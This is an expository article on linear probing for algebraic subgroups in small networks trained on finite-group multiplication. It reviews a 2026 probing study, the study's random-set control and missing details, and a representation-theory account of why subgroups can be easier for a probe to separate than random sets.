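# Linear probes for subgroup membership in networks trained without subgroup labels

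## The setting: groups, subgroups, and a probe on a trained network

Linear probing for subgroup membership is a way to examine the internal activations of a small neural network. A researcher trains the network to multiply elements of a finite group without giving it any information about the group's subgroups. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, called a probe, to the activations to test whether a flat boundary separates the members of some subgroup from everything else. "Subgroup" is used here in the algebraic sense of a group contained in a larger group, not a demographic group.

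Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* and report that it succeeds for some subgroups. They were interested in mathematical discovery, where a network built to answer one question about an unfamiliar object might contain other structure that a mathematician could extract. Finite groups suit a first trial because mathematicians already know which structure to look for.

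### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set G with an operation that combines any two elements of G into an element of G. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). G has an identity element e, with ea = ae = a for every a in G. Every element a has an inverse a⁻¹, with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. The order of the group, written |G|, is the number of its elements. In many groups, ab ≠ ba for some elements a and b.

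The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group called S3. Let r move the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1; r² is r done twice. Let s swap the objects in positions 2 and 3, t those in 1 and 3, and u those in 1 and 2. The product ab means "do b, then a", and the table gives it in row a, column b.

| | e | r | r² | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
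| **e** | e | r | r² | s | t | u |
| **r** | r | r² | e | u | s | t |
| **r²** | r² | e | r | t | u | s |
| **s** | s | t | u | e | r | r² |
| **t** | t | u | s | r² | e | r |
| **u** | u | s | t | r | r² | e |

A subgroup H is a subset of G that is itself a group under the same operation. For example, {e, r, r²} is a subgroup, since the nine cells at the top left contain only those three elements, but {e, r, s} is not, because rs = u falls outside it. Every group has {e} and itself as subgroups, but only the proper, non-trivial subgroups are worth probing for. S3 has four of these: {e, r, r²}, {e, s}, {e, t} and {e, u}.

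Multiplying every element of H on the left by a fixed element a of G gives a left coset of H. Each left coset has |H| elements, and every element of G is in exactly one of them, so |H| divides |G|. The number of left cosets, |G|/|H|, is the index of H. The subgroup {e, r, r²} has index 2, and its cosets are itself and {s, t, u}. The subgroup {e, s} has index 3, and its left cosets are {e, s}, {r, u} and {r², t}. Multiplying on the right instead gives the right cosets {e, s}, {r, t} and {r², u}, which divide G differently.

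A subgroup is normal when its left and right cosets coincide. In that case the cosets form a group, because the coset of ab depends only on the cosets of a and b. For {e, r, r²}, this is visible in the table, which splits into four three-by-three blocks, each containing elements of a single coset. It fails for {e, s}, because e and s share a coset, yet er = r and sr = t lie in different left cosets.

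### The three families, and a prime that has no subgroups

The experiments use three families of groups. The cyclic group C_n consists of the numbers 0 to n−1 under addition modulo n, which wraps round to 0 after n−1. The dihedral group D_n consists of the n rotations and n reflections that carry a regular n-sided polygon onto itself, so its order is 2n, and D30 has 60 elements. The rotations form a subgroup of index 2. The symmetric group S_n consists of all n! permutations, or rearrangements, of n objects. The even permutations, those that an even number of swaps can produce, form the alternating subgroup A_n, which contains half of S_n. In S3, this subgroup is again {e, r, r²}. The rotation subgroup and A_n are both normal because every subgroup of index 2 is normal.

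A cyclic group of order n has exactly one subgroup for each divisor of n. C100 has nine divisors and so seven proper, non-trivial subgroups (own arithmetic), including the 50 even numbers. A cyclic group of prime order has none, so there is no such subgroup to probe for in networks trained on C113, the group that researchers have studied most closely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm of a network trained on addition modulo 113, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, pointed out that this task is group multiplication in C113. The task remains standard, and both *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) and *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) use it.

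The choice of operation affects which subgroups there are to probe. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, observe that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task, up to renaming the symbols, as adding modulo p−1. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists both the sum and the product modulo 113 as targets. With zero left out, multiplication modulo 113 gives the group C112, which has eight proper, non-trivial subgroups (own arithmetic).

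### The training task

The network is trained to complete a multiplication table. It receives an ordered pair (a, b) and has to output ab, one of |G| possible answers. Power and colleagues represented each element by an abstract symbol, so the input doesn't show an element's internal structure, such as the decimal digits of a number or the list of positions for a permutation. The network can learn regularities only from how the symbols combine in the training examples.

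The usual encoding is one-hot. An element of S3 becomes a list of six numbers, five zeros and a single 1 whose place identifies the element. A plain feed-forward network takes the two lists end to end, so for the pair (r, s) the input x has twelve entries, with a 1 in the second place and another in the tenth. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) writes the smallest such network in one line:

h(x) = ReLU(Wx), f(x) = Vh(x)

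W and V are tables of adjustable weights. Multiplying the input by W gives a set of weighted sums, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The resulting list h(x) is the hidden activation for that pair, with one number per hidden unit. Multiplying h(x) by V gives one score per possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. A deeper network repeats the ReLU step, and each repetition is a layer with its own hidden activations.

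Transformers, the architecture behind language models, take the pair as a sequence of tokens. Kvinge and colleagues use the tokens a, b and an equals sign, and their network predicts the product from its activations at the equals sign.

Training adjusts the weights until the right products score highest on part of the table, and the rest is used for testing. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for C113. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for S5, which left 8,640 for testing. Kvinge and colleagues used 80% in the runs whose settings they list. Jeong and colleagues stress that their test pairs contain only new combinations of familiar elements. A good test score therefore shows that the network can combine known elements in new ways, but doesn't measure how it handles elements absent from training.

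Networks often succeed on the test pairs only late in training. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to get there on the other half. They called this grokking, where a network fits its training data early and generalises suddenly, much later. In 20 runs on S5 by Jeong and colleagues, every network had memorised its training pairs by step 390, but the median run reached 95% test accuracy only at step 64,050, and runs ranged from 27,600 to 160,500. The delay depends on the set-up, and Power and colleagues found that the two accuracies tend to rise together when there is more training data.

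Because of grokking, "a trained network" can mean one that has only fit its training data or one that also generalizes. At step 1,000 on S5, a probe would be reading activations from a network that gets every training product right but performs at chance on the others. Chou and colleagues find that the hidden activations improve gradually throughout the delay before the network generalizes, so the internal change may be less abrupt than the rise in test score.

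### The probe and its labels

A linear probe classifies a hidden activation h by computing a weighted sum, w·h + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. It assigns the label 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a flat boundary separates the two labels in the space of activations. Logistic regression is usually used to choose w and c. It turns the sum into the probability that the label is 1, 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + c))), and adjusts w and c to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

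The name and the general method go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, because a probe must not influence what it measures. They also noted that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to a series of papers from 2015 onwards, many of which tried to recover syntactic categories or sentence length from the activations of language-processing networks.

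In their experiments, Alain and Bengio trained the probes on the same labels as the network, the image classes, and Chou and colleagues do the same with group products. We should expect these probes to have some success, because training pushes the last layer towards activations that a linear classifier can sort into those classes. Alain and Bengio noted that one could also fit a probe to different labels, and a subgroup probe does this. The network's training objective has no term that rewards a boundary around a subgroup.

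The network and the probe use different labels. The network's labels are products. The probe's labels come from the researcher, who has to know the subgroup H beforehand and uses it to mark every example. Kvinge and colleagues use 1 if a and b both lie in H and 0 otherwise, which we can call the pair label. For H = {e, r, r²} in S3, three inputs are labeled as follows.

| Input (a, b) | Network's label: the product | Probe's pair label |
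|---|---|---|
| (r, r) | r² | 1 |
| (r, s) | u | 0 |
| (s, t) | r | 0 |

In the last row, the product lies in H although neither input does. A researcher could instead label each pair by the coset containing the product ab, which would put (s, t) in the same class as (r, r). With either choice, the network is trained without subgroup labels, while the probe is a supervised classifier trained on them.

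That supervision makes the result awkward to interpret. Kvinge and colleagues point out that for a feed-forward network, the pair label should be easy to predict from the raw one-hot input. One suitable probe (own working) has a weight of 1 on the entries for e, r and r² in each half of the input, 0 everywhere else, and a threshold of 1.5. The weighted sum is 2 when both elements lie in H and at most 1 otherwise, so the probe classifies every pair correctly. But the same construction works for any subset of the group, including {e, r, s}, which is not a subgroup.

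Random weights can help a probe too. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer.

There is some reason to expect more than this from a network that has grokked. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on S5, without using subgroup labels, and found that the permutations formed clusters. Each cluster was a coset of a particular subgroup of order 10 (my calculation from the generators they give) or of a conjugate, a copy of that subgroup with the five objects renamed. This suggests that a network can reflect subgroups even when its training data contain no information labeled by subgroup, though the plot shows output weights rather than hidden activations, and Power and colleagues report such clear structure only for some networks. A probe that scores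 well on H may have found such structure, or it may have done no more than the hand-written weights above, so we need to know when its success shows something that the network learned.

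## The 2026 experiment that found subgroups in hidden activations

Kvinge and colleagues tested whether a probe's success has anything to do with algebra by comparing labels for membership in a subgroup with labels for membership in a random set of the same size. Probes generally scored substantially higher on the subgroup. But the result varied a lot between training runs, and in some networks that multiplied accurately, the subgroup probe did little better than guessing.

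### The networks and the subgroups

The experiments cover fifteen groups: seven cyclic groups with orders from 64 to 512, the symmetric groups S4, S5 and S6, and the dihedral groups D30, D50, D60, D120 and D240. Two of the cyclic groups, C67 and C257, have prime order, so they have no nontrivial proper subgroup to probe. Kvinge and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings and list the ones used for their two plots of probe scores.

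| | Transformer on S5 | Feed-forward network on D30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 4 attention blocks, 4 MLP blocks, width 1,000 | depth 2, width 1,000 |
| **Training pairs** | 80% of 14,400 | 80% of 3,600 |
| **Learning rate** | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| **Weight decay** | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| **Networks trained** | 3 | 3 |

An attention block moves information between the tokens of a sequence, and an MLP block is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The transformers are decoder-only, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The equals sign comes last, so it can receive information from both a and b. The width is the number of activations at each token. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, which discourages solutions that need large weights.

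The subgroups named in the paper are those of order 50 and order 20 in C100 (the even numbers and the multiples of 5), the rotations in D30 and D50, and A5, the 60 even permutations in S5. All five are normal, and all except the multiples of 5 contain exactly half of their group's elements. The published evidence therefore covers large normal subgroups, but not subgroups like {e, s} in S3, whose left and right cosets differ.

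Kvinge and colleagues admit that the benefit of representing subgroups is less clear than that of representing commutativity or the identity. They suggest one possible reason a network might do so, which is to compute with the Chinese remainder theorem. For instance, a network could add two numbers modulo 100 by adding them modulo 4 and modulo 25 and then combining the two remainders (own example). Such a network would need the remainders modulo 4, and the numbers with remainder 0 or 2 are the even numbers.

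### How they fitted the probes

Kvinge and colleagues collected the hidden activations for pairs (a, b) at successive points in training and fitted a linear probe to predict the pair label, which is 1 only when both elements lie in H. They took the activations after each ReLU layer in the feed-forward networks and after each attention layer in the transformers.

They expected the two architectures to behave differently. In a feed-forward network, the probe's task is easy at the raw input but should get harder as later layers transform the pair into its product. In a transformer, the equals sign is the same token for every pair, so a probe on it can't succeed before the first attention layer. After that, attention copies information about the two elements to the equals sign. If that information is enough to identify both elements, a probe can look up which ones belong to H, as it can with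 the raw input of a feed-forward network.

A high score could therefore mean only that the activations still identify a and b. To test for this, the researchers also trained probes on a random set R that has as many elements as H but is not a subgroup. We call this the random-set control, and we call the score on H minus the score on R the gap. A probe that only looks up elements should score about the same on R as on H, so a positive gap suggests that the activations favour the subgroup.

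The paper's descriptions of this control are not quite consistent. The main text describes R as a random selection of |H| elements, but the plot caption refers to "a random labeling of the group". The two could easily mean the same thing. Labeling the pairs at random, without reference to any set of elements, would have made the control much harder for a linear probe and inflated the gap. The main text is more precise, so it is reasonable to assume that the experiment used random sets of elements.

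### What the probes found

Scores were generally substantially higher on subgroups than on random sets, and the gap was clearest in later layers. Kvinge and colleagues attribute this to the "clean input encoding" having less influence there. We would hope to see this pattern, because at an early layer the lookup strategy works for any set and can hide a difference between H and R.

They plot the scores over training for A5 in the S5 transformer and for the rotations in the D30 feed-forward network. The D30 plot averages three networks with different random starting weights and shows a 95% confidence interval. They left the interval out for S5 because the transformers differed too much from one another for it to be useful. Three networks are a small sample, and the S5 result in particular is better evidence that the gap can occur than of its usual size.

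In the paper's text, Kvinge and colleagues stress that some networks predict the group operation with high accuracy even though the probe remains "close to guessing". In the abstract, they more confidently describe classifiers that "reliably distinguish between elements of certain subgroups". That holds for some networks, but a probe will not necessarily find A5 in the activations of a network trained on S5.

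In the S5 transformers, whether the probe could detect A5 seemed to depend on how long the network took to learn. An epoch is one pass through the 11,520 training pairs (own arithmetic). The probe couldn't detect A5 in networks that converged after 20 to 50 epochs, but it could in those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues hypothesise that the "cleaner solutions" that tend to come with grokking may capture more algebraic structure.

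The hypothesis is plausible, but this observation gives it little support. Kvinge and colleagues describe a trend they noticed and don't say how many networks fit it and how many didn't. Slow convergence also differs from grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it fits the training pairs. They don't report such a delay, and training on 80% of the table makes a long one less likely, since Power and colleagues saw the delay shrink as the training share grew. Jeong and colleagues, whose S5 networks did grok, trained on half as much of the table.

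A simpler difference between the two sets of networks is that the slow ones trained longer, and so spent more time under weight decay, before they converged. One useful test would be to keep training the fast ones past 100 epochs and probe them again. If A5 then appeared, the amount of training would matter more than the path by which the network reached its solution. Either way, Kvinge and colleagues seem right to conclude from the variation that researchers should train many networks with different settings and starting weights, rather than stop at the first one that multiplies correctly.

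### Other tests for algebraic concepts

The probe was one of several tests, and another test for subgroups came out negative. Kvinge and colleagues tracked the network's accuracy on products of two elements of H, and it followed overall accuracy across all groups, subgroups, architectures and settings. Accuracy inside H never rose early, as it would have if the network had learned a small subgroup first and built up to the whole group, the way a person might. So the evidence for subgroups comes entirely from the network's activations, not its answers.

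The researchers found more evidence of commutativity. In a cyclic group ab = ba, so they measured how often a network gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), right or wrong. A perfectly accurate network would always do so, even if it were only a lookup table. They therefore compared this rate with how often the network gives the same answer to any two pairs that share a product, such as 30 + 40 and 50 + 20 in C100.

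Both rates start high because a new network tends to give the same wrong answer to everything. They then fall before rising towards 1. The rate for swapped pairs falls less and recovers sooner. The activations for swapped pairs are also more alike than those for other pairs with equal products.

Kvinge and colleagues also ran a version that left one element out of all the training pairs. For pairs containing that element, agreement between the two orders stayed above the 1 in 100 expected from independent guesses in C100, but it didn't recover after its initial drop. Part of the agreement may come from the architecture, since a transformer represents a token in nearly the same way in either position. The researchers mention this advantage and consider each test relatively weak evidence on its own.

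The 2026 experiment found no sign that the networks had learned the identity element, e. Their accuracy on products with e tracked their overall accuracy, and no network could reliably predict that ge = g for an element g that was missing from its training pairs. The experiment leaves open whether the networks never learned the identity or the tests missed it.

The test with missing elements may have been impossible to pass. If g never appears as an input, training never adjusts the input weights for g. Unless the network shares weights between its input and output symbols, nothing connects g as an input with g as an answer (own deduction). A network could treat e as special for every element that appeared as an input in training and still fail. The accuracy test is fairer, but products with e make up only 239 of the 14,400 pairs in S5, or about 1.7% (own arithmetic), so a special rule for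 them would simplify little of the task. This fits a rule of thumb proposed by Kvinge and colleagues that small networks are more likely to learn a property if it simplifies the task for many inputs.

### Transformers that learned an identity rule

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result on a different task in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained transformers on long sequences of products written with 16 letters. They reassigned the letters to group elements for every sequence, so a network couldn't store a multiplication table in its weights. It had to infer each letter's role from the products earlier in the sequence. For example, if a sequence contains zy = y, then z must be the identity, and zx must be x.

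Todd and colleagues trained their main network, which had four layers and a width of 1,024, on sequences of 200 products. It answered almost perfectly when the identity rule was enough to determine the product and it couldn't copy the answer, because neither the product nor its reverse had appeared earlier. In the last attention layer, they found one head that raised the scores of both letters in the question and another that lowered the score of the known identity, which left the correct letter with the highest score.

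The researchers confirmed part of this by shifting the activations on 5,000 questions that did not involve the identity, along a direction that separates identity questions from the rest. The network then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false product that made the left letter look like the identity, the network answered with the right letter 96.1% of the time. When the false product made the right letter look like the identity, it answered with the left letter 79.6% of the time.

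The same network also learned a rule based on closure, the fact that the product of two elements of a group is also in the group. A sequence may mix several groups, so the network must first identify which letters belong with those in the question. It then eliminates answers already taken by other products. For example, if xb = g, then xy can't be g unless y = b. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the activations that encodes the set of letters that belong together. Transplanting this part from one sequence into another changed the answer as predicted in over 99% of cases. Linear probes on it were 91–96% accurate at detecting whether a letter was in the set.

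This is also a membership probe, but it tests which group a letter belongs to rather than whether an element lies in a subgroup. The training objective also rewards the network for identifying the letter's group, because after the first letter of a product it has to predict the second, which must come from the same group. By contrast, a network that completes a fixed multiplication table never has to output anything about H.

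The two tasks also differ in how often the identity is useful. Among the problems Todd and colleagues sampled where copying was impossible, the identity rule solved 28.7%. Their training groups had at most ten elements, and even in a group of order 10 the identity is a factor in 19% of products (own arithmetic), compared with 1.7% in S5. A network also can't memorize these products one by one, because the letters' meanings change. So the fixed-table networks probably lack the concept of an identity because of their task, not because small transformers are generally unable to learn it.

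Repeated runs were also more consistent. Todd and colleagues saw networks with different starting weights and configurations go through the same stages of learning in the same order. The networks learned closure early and the identity rule later.

### What is missing from the published account

Several details that affect the subgroup result are absent from the account that Kvinge and colleagues give:

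- They don't say whether they balanced the two labels. When H is half the group, only a quarter of all pairs have label 1 (own arithmetic), so "close to guessing" could mean 50% or 75% accuracy.
- They give the 80/20 split for the network's data but none for the probe's. If they scored the probe on the pairs used to fit it, some of its success could be memorization.
- They don't mention regularization, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small and limits how much it can memorize.
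- They don't report how many random sets they drew. A single set could be unusually easy or hard to separate.
- They show probe scores only as curves, and don't state what share of the networks had a clear gap.

Public code would settle most of these points, but neither the preprint of 29 January 2026 nor the proceedings page for Kvinge and colleagues links to any. Todd and colleagues have released their code, data generation and trained weights. Larger samples are feasible for networks this small. In a June 2026 forum post, *How a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, Brook compared coset probes with random partitions over 105 runs, though with product labels and different groups.

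Kvinge and colleagues also ran no causal test. They read the activations but never changed them, so we can't tell whether a network uses the boundary that the probe finds. Such tests exist for related networks. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) swaps coset information between sequences to see whether the predictions change to match. In *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026) combined probes with ablations, which disable selected attention heads, but their transformers computed statistics of a single permutation, such as the length of its longest increasing subsequence, rather than products in a group.

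## Why a subgroup can be easier to separate than a random set

Kvinge and colleagues measured a gap between subgroups and random sets but did not derive it from the algebra. Representation theory, which describes groups with matrices, gives a reason to expect it. Any set of group elements can be written as a sum of wave-like functions on the group. The sum for a subgroup uses only a few of these functions, while the sum for a random set uses nearly all of them. If a network keeps only a few of the functions, a probe may separate the subgroup but not the random set.

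### Waves on a cyclic group

The elements of C100 can be placed evenly round a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, so that element g has coordinates cos(2πg/100) and sin(2πg/100). This is frequency 1, because counting from 0 to 99 goes round the circle once. At frequency k, every angle is k times as large, so the same count goes round k times. Frequencies above 50 only repeat the lower ones in mirror image.

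Frequency 0 gives a constant function, and frequency 50 gives a function that is +1 on even numbers and −1 on odd ones. The other 49 frequencies each give a cosine and a sine, for 100 functions in all (own arithmetic). Every function on C100 is a weighted sum of these 100 in exactly one way, and the discrete Fourier transform computes the weights.

A set's indicator is the function that equals 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere. Suppose for now that a probe reads activations that depend on a single element g and contain only some of the frequencies. The probe can then form any weighted sum of the cosines and sines at those frequencies, plus a constant. For the two subgroups of C100 that Kvinge and colleagues name, the indicators are short sums (own working):

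- The even numbers: 1/2 + 1/2 cos(πg), which uses only frequency 50.
- The multiples of 5: 1/5 + 2/5 cos(2πg/5) + 2/5 cos(4πg/5), which uses frequencies 20 and 40.

A probe only has to put each number on the correct side of a threshold, not reproduce the indicator. For the multiples of 5, frequency 20 is enough by itself. Its cosine is 1 on every multiple of 5 and at most 0.31 on every other number, so a threshold of 0.65 separates the subgroup from the rest.

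A random set of 50 elements has no such short formula. On average, its variation is spread equally over the 99 non-constant functions, so frequency 50 accounts for about 1% of it, compared with 100% for the even numbers. A probe with access only to frequency 50 would separate even from odd numbers perfectly but average about 54% accuracy on random sets of 50 (own arithmetic).

Frequency 1 has the opposite effect. All 100 elements sit at different points on the circle, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But a line divides the circle into two arcs, and even and odd numbers alternate within each arc. An arc can contain at most one more even number than odd, so the best line sorts evens from odds with 51% accuracy (own working). Activations can thus be different for every element even when a linear probe can't reliably separate the even numbers from the odd ones.

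### From frequencies to irreps

The circle can represent addition because adding two elements adds their angles. The rotation for g at frequency k is the two-by-two matrix ρ(g) with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), where θ = 2πkg/100. The matrix for a sum of two elements is the product of their matrices.

A representation of a group G assigns an invertible matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). Its dimension d is the number of rows in each matrix. A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if there is no smaller nonzero space that every matrix maps into itself. Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreps. The character of a representation is the function that maps each element a to the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a). For a one-dimensional irrep, this sum is the single entry of ρ(a).

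Each entry of ρ(g) is a function on G, and the entries of one irrep span its irrep block. For C100, each block corresponds to one frequency. Blocks of different irreps are orthogonal, meaning that the product of a function from one block and a function from another sums to zero over G. Every function on G is a sum of functions from the blocks. Chughtai and colleagues use both facts to measure how much of a network's weights belongs to each irrep.

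S5 has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, and its block contains the constant functions. The sign irrep assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The four-dimensional standard irrep comes from the 5×5 permutation matrices, which have a 1 in row i and column j when the permutation moves object j to position i. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves four dimensions. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign irrep gives another irrep of dimension 4. The remaining three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6. An irrep of dimension d contributes d² independent functions, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the order of S5.

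Large subgroups need few blocks. Multiplying on the left by g permutes the left cosets of H, which gives a permutation matrix with one row and one column per coset. The entry in the row and column for H is 1 exactly when gH = H, that is, when g lies in H. So the indicator of H is a single entry of a representation whose dimension is the index of H. When that representation breaks up into irreps, their dimensions add up to the index, so a subgroup of small index can involve only a few small irreps (own derivation of a standard result). This argument doesn't apply to a random set, which has no cosets for the group to permute.

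A5 has index 2 in S5, so its indicator, (1 + sign(g))/2, uses two one-dimensional irreps. The rotations in D30 also have index 2, and their indicator has the same form, with sign(g) replaced by a character that is +1 on rotations and −1 on reflections.

The same reasoning covers subgroups that are not normal. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that fix the fifth object form a subgroup of index 5, which is the sum of the dimensions of the trivial and standard irreps (1 + 4). The subgroup's indicator is the bottom-right entry of the permutation matrix, which is 1 when the permutation fixes the fifth object and 0 otherwise.

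F20 is another non-normal subgroup of S5. If the objects are numbered 0 to 4, it consists of the 20 permutations that send x to mx + c modulo 5, with m not zero. Its index is 6, so the representation on its cosets has six dimensions. The trivial irrep accounts for one, and the other five could be a five-dimensional irrep or the sign plus a four-dimensional one. The sign can appear only if every member of the subgroup is even, but the permutation that sends x to 2x is odd, so F20 needs a five-dimensional irrep (own working). F20 is harder to detect in a network than A5 because it depends on a larger and quite different irrep, not because it is smaller.

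### When no linear probe can succeed

If the activations lack all the blocks that a subgroup depends on, a linear probe can't separate it perfectly, however long it trains. The proof takes a few lines (own derivation). Let p = |H|/|G|, and write the indicator of H as p + f(g), where f is the non-constant part. The probe's score for g is

s(g) = w·h(g) + c,

where h(g) is the activation. Suppose that the activations, as functions on G, have no component in any of the blocks that make up f. Each entry of h(g) is then orthogonal to f. The constant c is orthogonal to f as well, since f adds up to zero over the group. So the sum of s(g)f(g) over G is zero, and because f is the indicator minus p,

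sum of s(g) over H = p × sum of s(g) over G.

Dividing both sides by |H| shows that the average score on H equals the average score on the whole group, and therefore also the average score outside H. A perfect probe cannot exist, because it would give every member of H a positive score and every other element a score of zero or less, making the averages on H and outside H differ.

The proof rules out perfect separation, but a probe can still score somewhat above chance. For example, the probe on frequency 1 sorts evens from odds with 51% accuracy. If the activations contain all of the necessary blocks in full, a probe can reproduce the indicator exactly. If they contain only some of those blocks, the outcome depends on the subgroup, as in the example of the multiples of 5.

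Hidden activations in the experiments belong to a pair (a, b), not to a single element, but the argument carries over. Pairs form a group of their own when we multiply them entry by entry, and the pairs with both elements in H are a subgroup of it. The pair label is the indicator of that subgroup. For A5 it equals

(1 + sign(a) + sign(b) + sign(ab))/4,

because sign(a) × sign(b) = sign(ab). For the product label, we can average the activations over all pairs that have the same product and apply the proof to the averages.

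### How a later layer can supply a missing irrep

The limit holds for the particular layer that the probe reads. A later layer may contain irreps that an earlier one lacked, because ReLU changes the shape of a wave and so adds multiples of its frequency, called harmonics. Applied to a cosine, it gives

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + 1/2 cos x + 2/(3π) cos 2x − 2/(15π) cos 4x + …

The strongest new term has double the original frequency, so in C100 frequency 25 can produce frequency 50. At frequency 25, the elements fall on the four corners of a square according to their remainder modulo 4, with the even numbers at two opposite corners. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, or 75% of the elements. But ReLU(cos(πg/2)) + ReLU(−cos(πg/2)) is 1 on every even number and 0 on every odd one, so two hidden units make the even numbers perfectly separable (own working).

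Frequency 1 is far less useful because it reaches frequency 50 only at its 50th multiple, where the term has less than a thousandth of the original wave's strength (own arithmetic). A probe would need very large weights to read that term, and regularization discourages large weights.

One of the feed-forward networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on C118 fits this pattern exactly. They list the frequencies in its outputs, roughly in the order it learned them, as 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, followed by 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. By our own arithmetic, the last six are the doubles of the first six, once we replace any frequency above 59 with 118 minus that frequency. Most but not all of the doubles appear in their other three feed-forward runs on C118, and none appear in their four transformer runs on C118.

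For dihedral groups, ReLU can separate the rotations from the reflections using a single two-dimensional irrep that sends each rotation to a rotation matrix with angle θ and each reflection to a reflection matrix. The diagonal entries sum to 2 cos θ for a rotation and 0 for a reflection. The difference of the other two entries is 2 sin θ for a rotation and 0 for a reflection. Applying ReLU to these two quantities and their negatives gives four outputs, which sum to at least 2 for every rotation and exactly 0 for every reflection (own working).

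Getting the sign from the standard irrep of S5 is harder. The sign of a permutation is the determinant of its standard matrix, and every term in a four-by-four determinant is a product of four entries. Products of two or three entries contain no sign component (own working). This may be one reason the D30 networks of Kvinge and colleagues agreed well enough for a confidence interval while their S5 transformers did not. The two experiments also used different architectures, which could have contributed to the difference.

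No layer can separate elements whose activations are already identical. If a network on C100 kept only frequencies that are multiples of 4, g and g + 25 would have identical activations, so neither a ReLU nor a probe could separate even elements from odd ones. Such a network couldn't add correctly, so an accurate network must retain the information needed to identify the members of every subgroup, though not necessarily in a form that a linear probe can use.

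### Which irreps a trained network contained

Chughtai and colleagues analyzed a network trained on S5 and found essentially only two of the group's six non-trivial irreps in it, the standard irrep and the sign. The network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 40% of the multiplication table with strong weight decay. Its input embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent a and b, each had rank 17 (17 independent directions) out of a possible 120. The standard irrep took up 16 of these directions and accounted for 93.0% of the variation in each embedding, while the sign took up 1 and accounted for 6.95%.

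The network learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Test loss fell sharply only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. An epoch here is a single training step on all the training pairs, so these numbers aren't comparable with Kvinge and colleagues' epoch counts.

At the end of training, 7 of the 128 hidden units carried the sign, 119 carried the standard irrep and 2 were always off. The sign units are simple enough to write down. Two of them compute a positive multiple of

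ReLU(sign(a) + sign(b)),

which is positive when both permutations are even and zero otherwise. Each of these units is therefore a perfect detector for the pair label of A5, and a probe could succeed by putting all its weight on one of them (own deduction). Other units respond only when both permutations are odd, or only to one of the two mixed cases. Adding the units for equal signs and subtracting those for unequal signs gives sign(ab), which settles the product label too.

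The network's performance depended little on this information. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activations that carries sign(ab), the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 0.0009, which is still very low. Removing the corresponding part for the standard irrep raised it to 7.55, worse than random guessing. A5 would be among the easiest subgroups to find in this network, even though it would also be among the least important for the network's answers.

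They concluded from these measurements that the network multiplies representation matrices and uses characters to compare the product with each possible answer. Later researchers have argued that the network uses an algorithm based on cosets instead. The irrep measurements are valid in either case, because projecting the weights onto irrep blocks doesn't require assuming a particular algorithm.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, a larger study, gives some further support for the idea that one-dimensional irreps show up in simple form. It analyses 40 saved transformers trained on long products in eleven groups. The researchers sorted hidden vectors by their class in the abelian quotient, the largest commutative group that a group's cosets can form. One-dimensional irreps distinguish exactly these classes, which for S5 are the even and odd permutations. The class averages usually lay in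 a small subspace whose geometry matched the quotient. This is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because averages can differ even when the individual vectors overlap.

### What such a network should reveal

If a probe can read only the sign and standard irreps, we can work out which subgroups of S5 it can separate perfectly. The table gives five examples from our own calculations.

| Subgroup of S5 | Order | Non-constant irreps in its indicator | Separable from sign and standard alone? |
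|---|---|---|---|
| A5, the even permutations | 60 | sign | yes |
| Permutations that fix one object | 24 | standard | yes |
| F20 | 20 | one of dimension 5 | no |
| Even permutations that fix one object | 12 | sign, standard, standard × sign | yes |
| D5, the symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | sign, both of dimension 5 | no |

The subgroup of order 12 is separable even though one of its irreps is missing, because a probe can add the indicator for fixing the object to the indicator for being even. The sum is 2 on the subgroup and at most 1 elsewhere.

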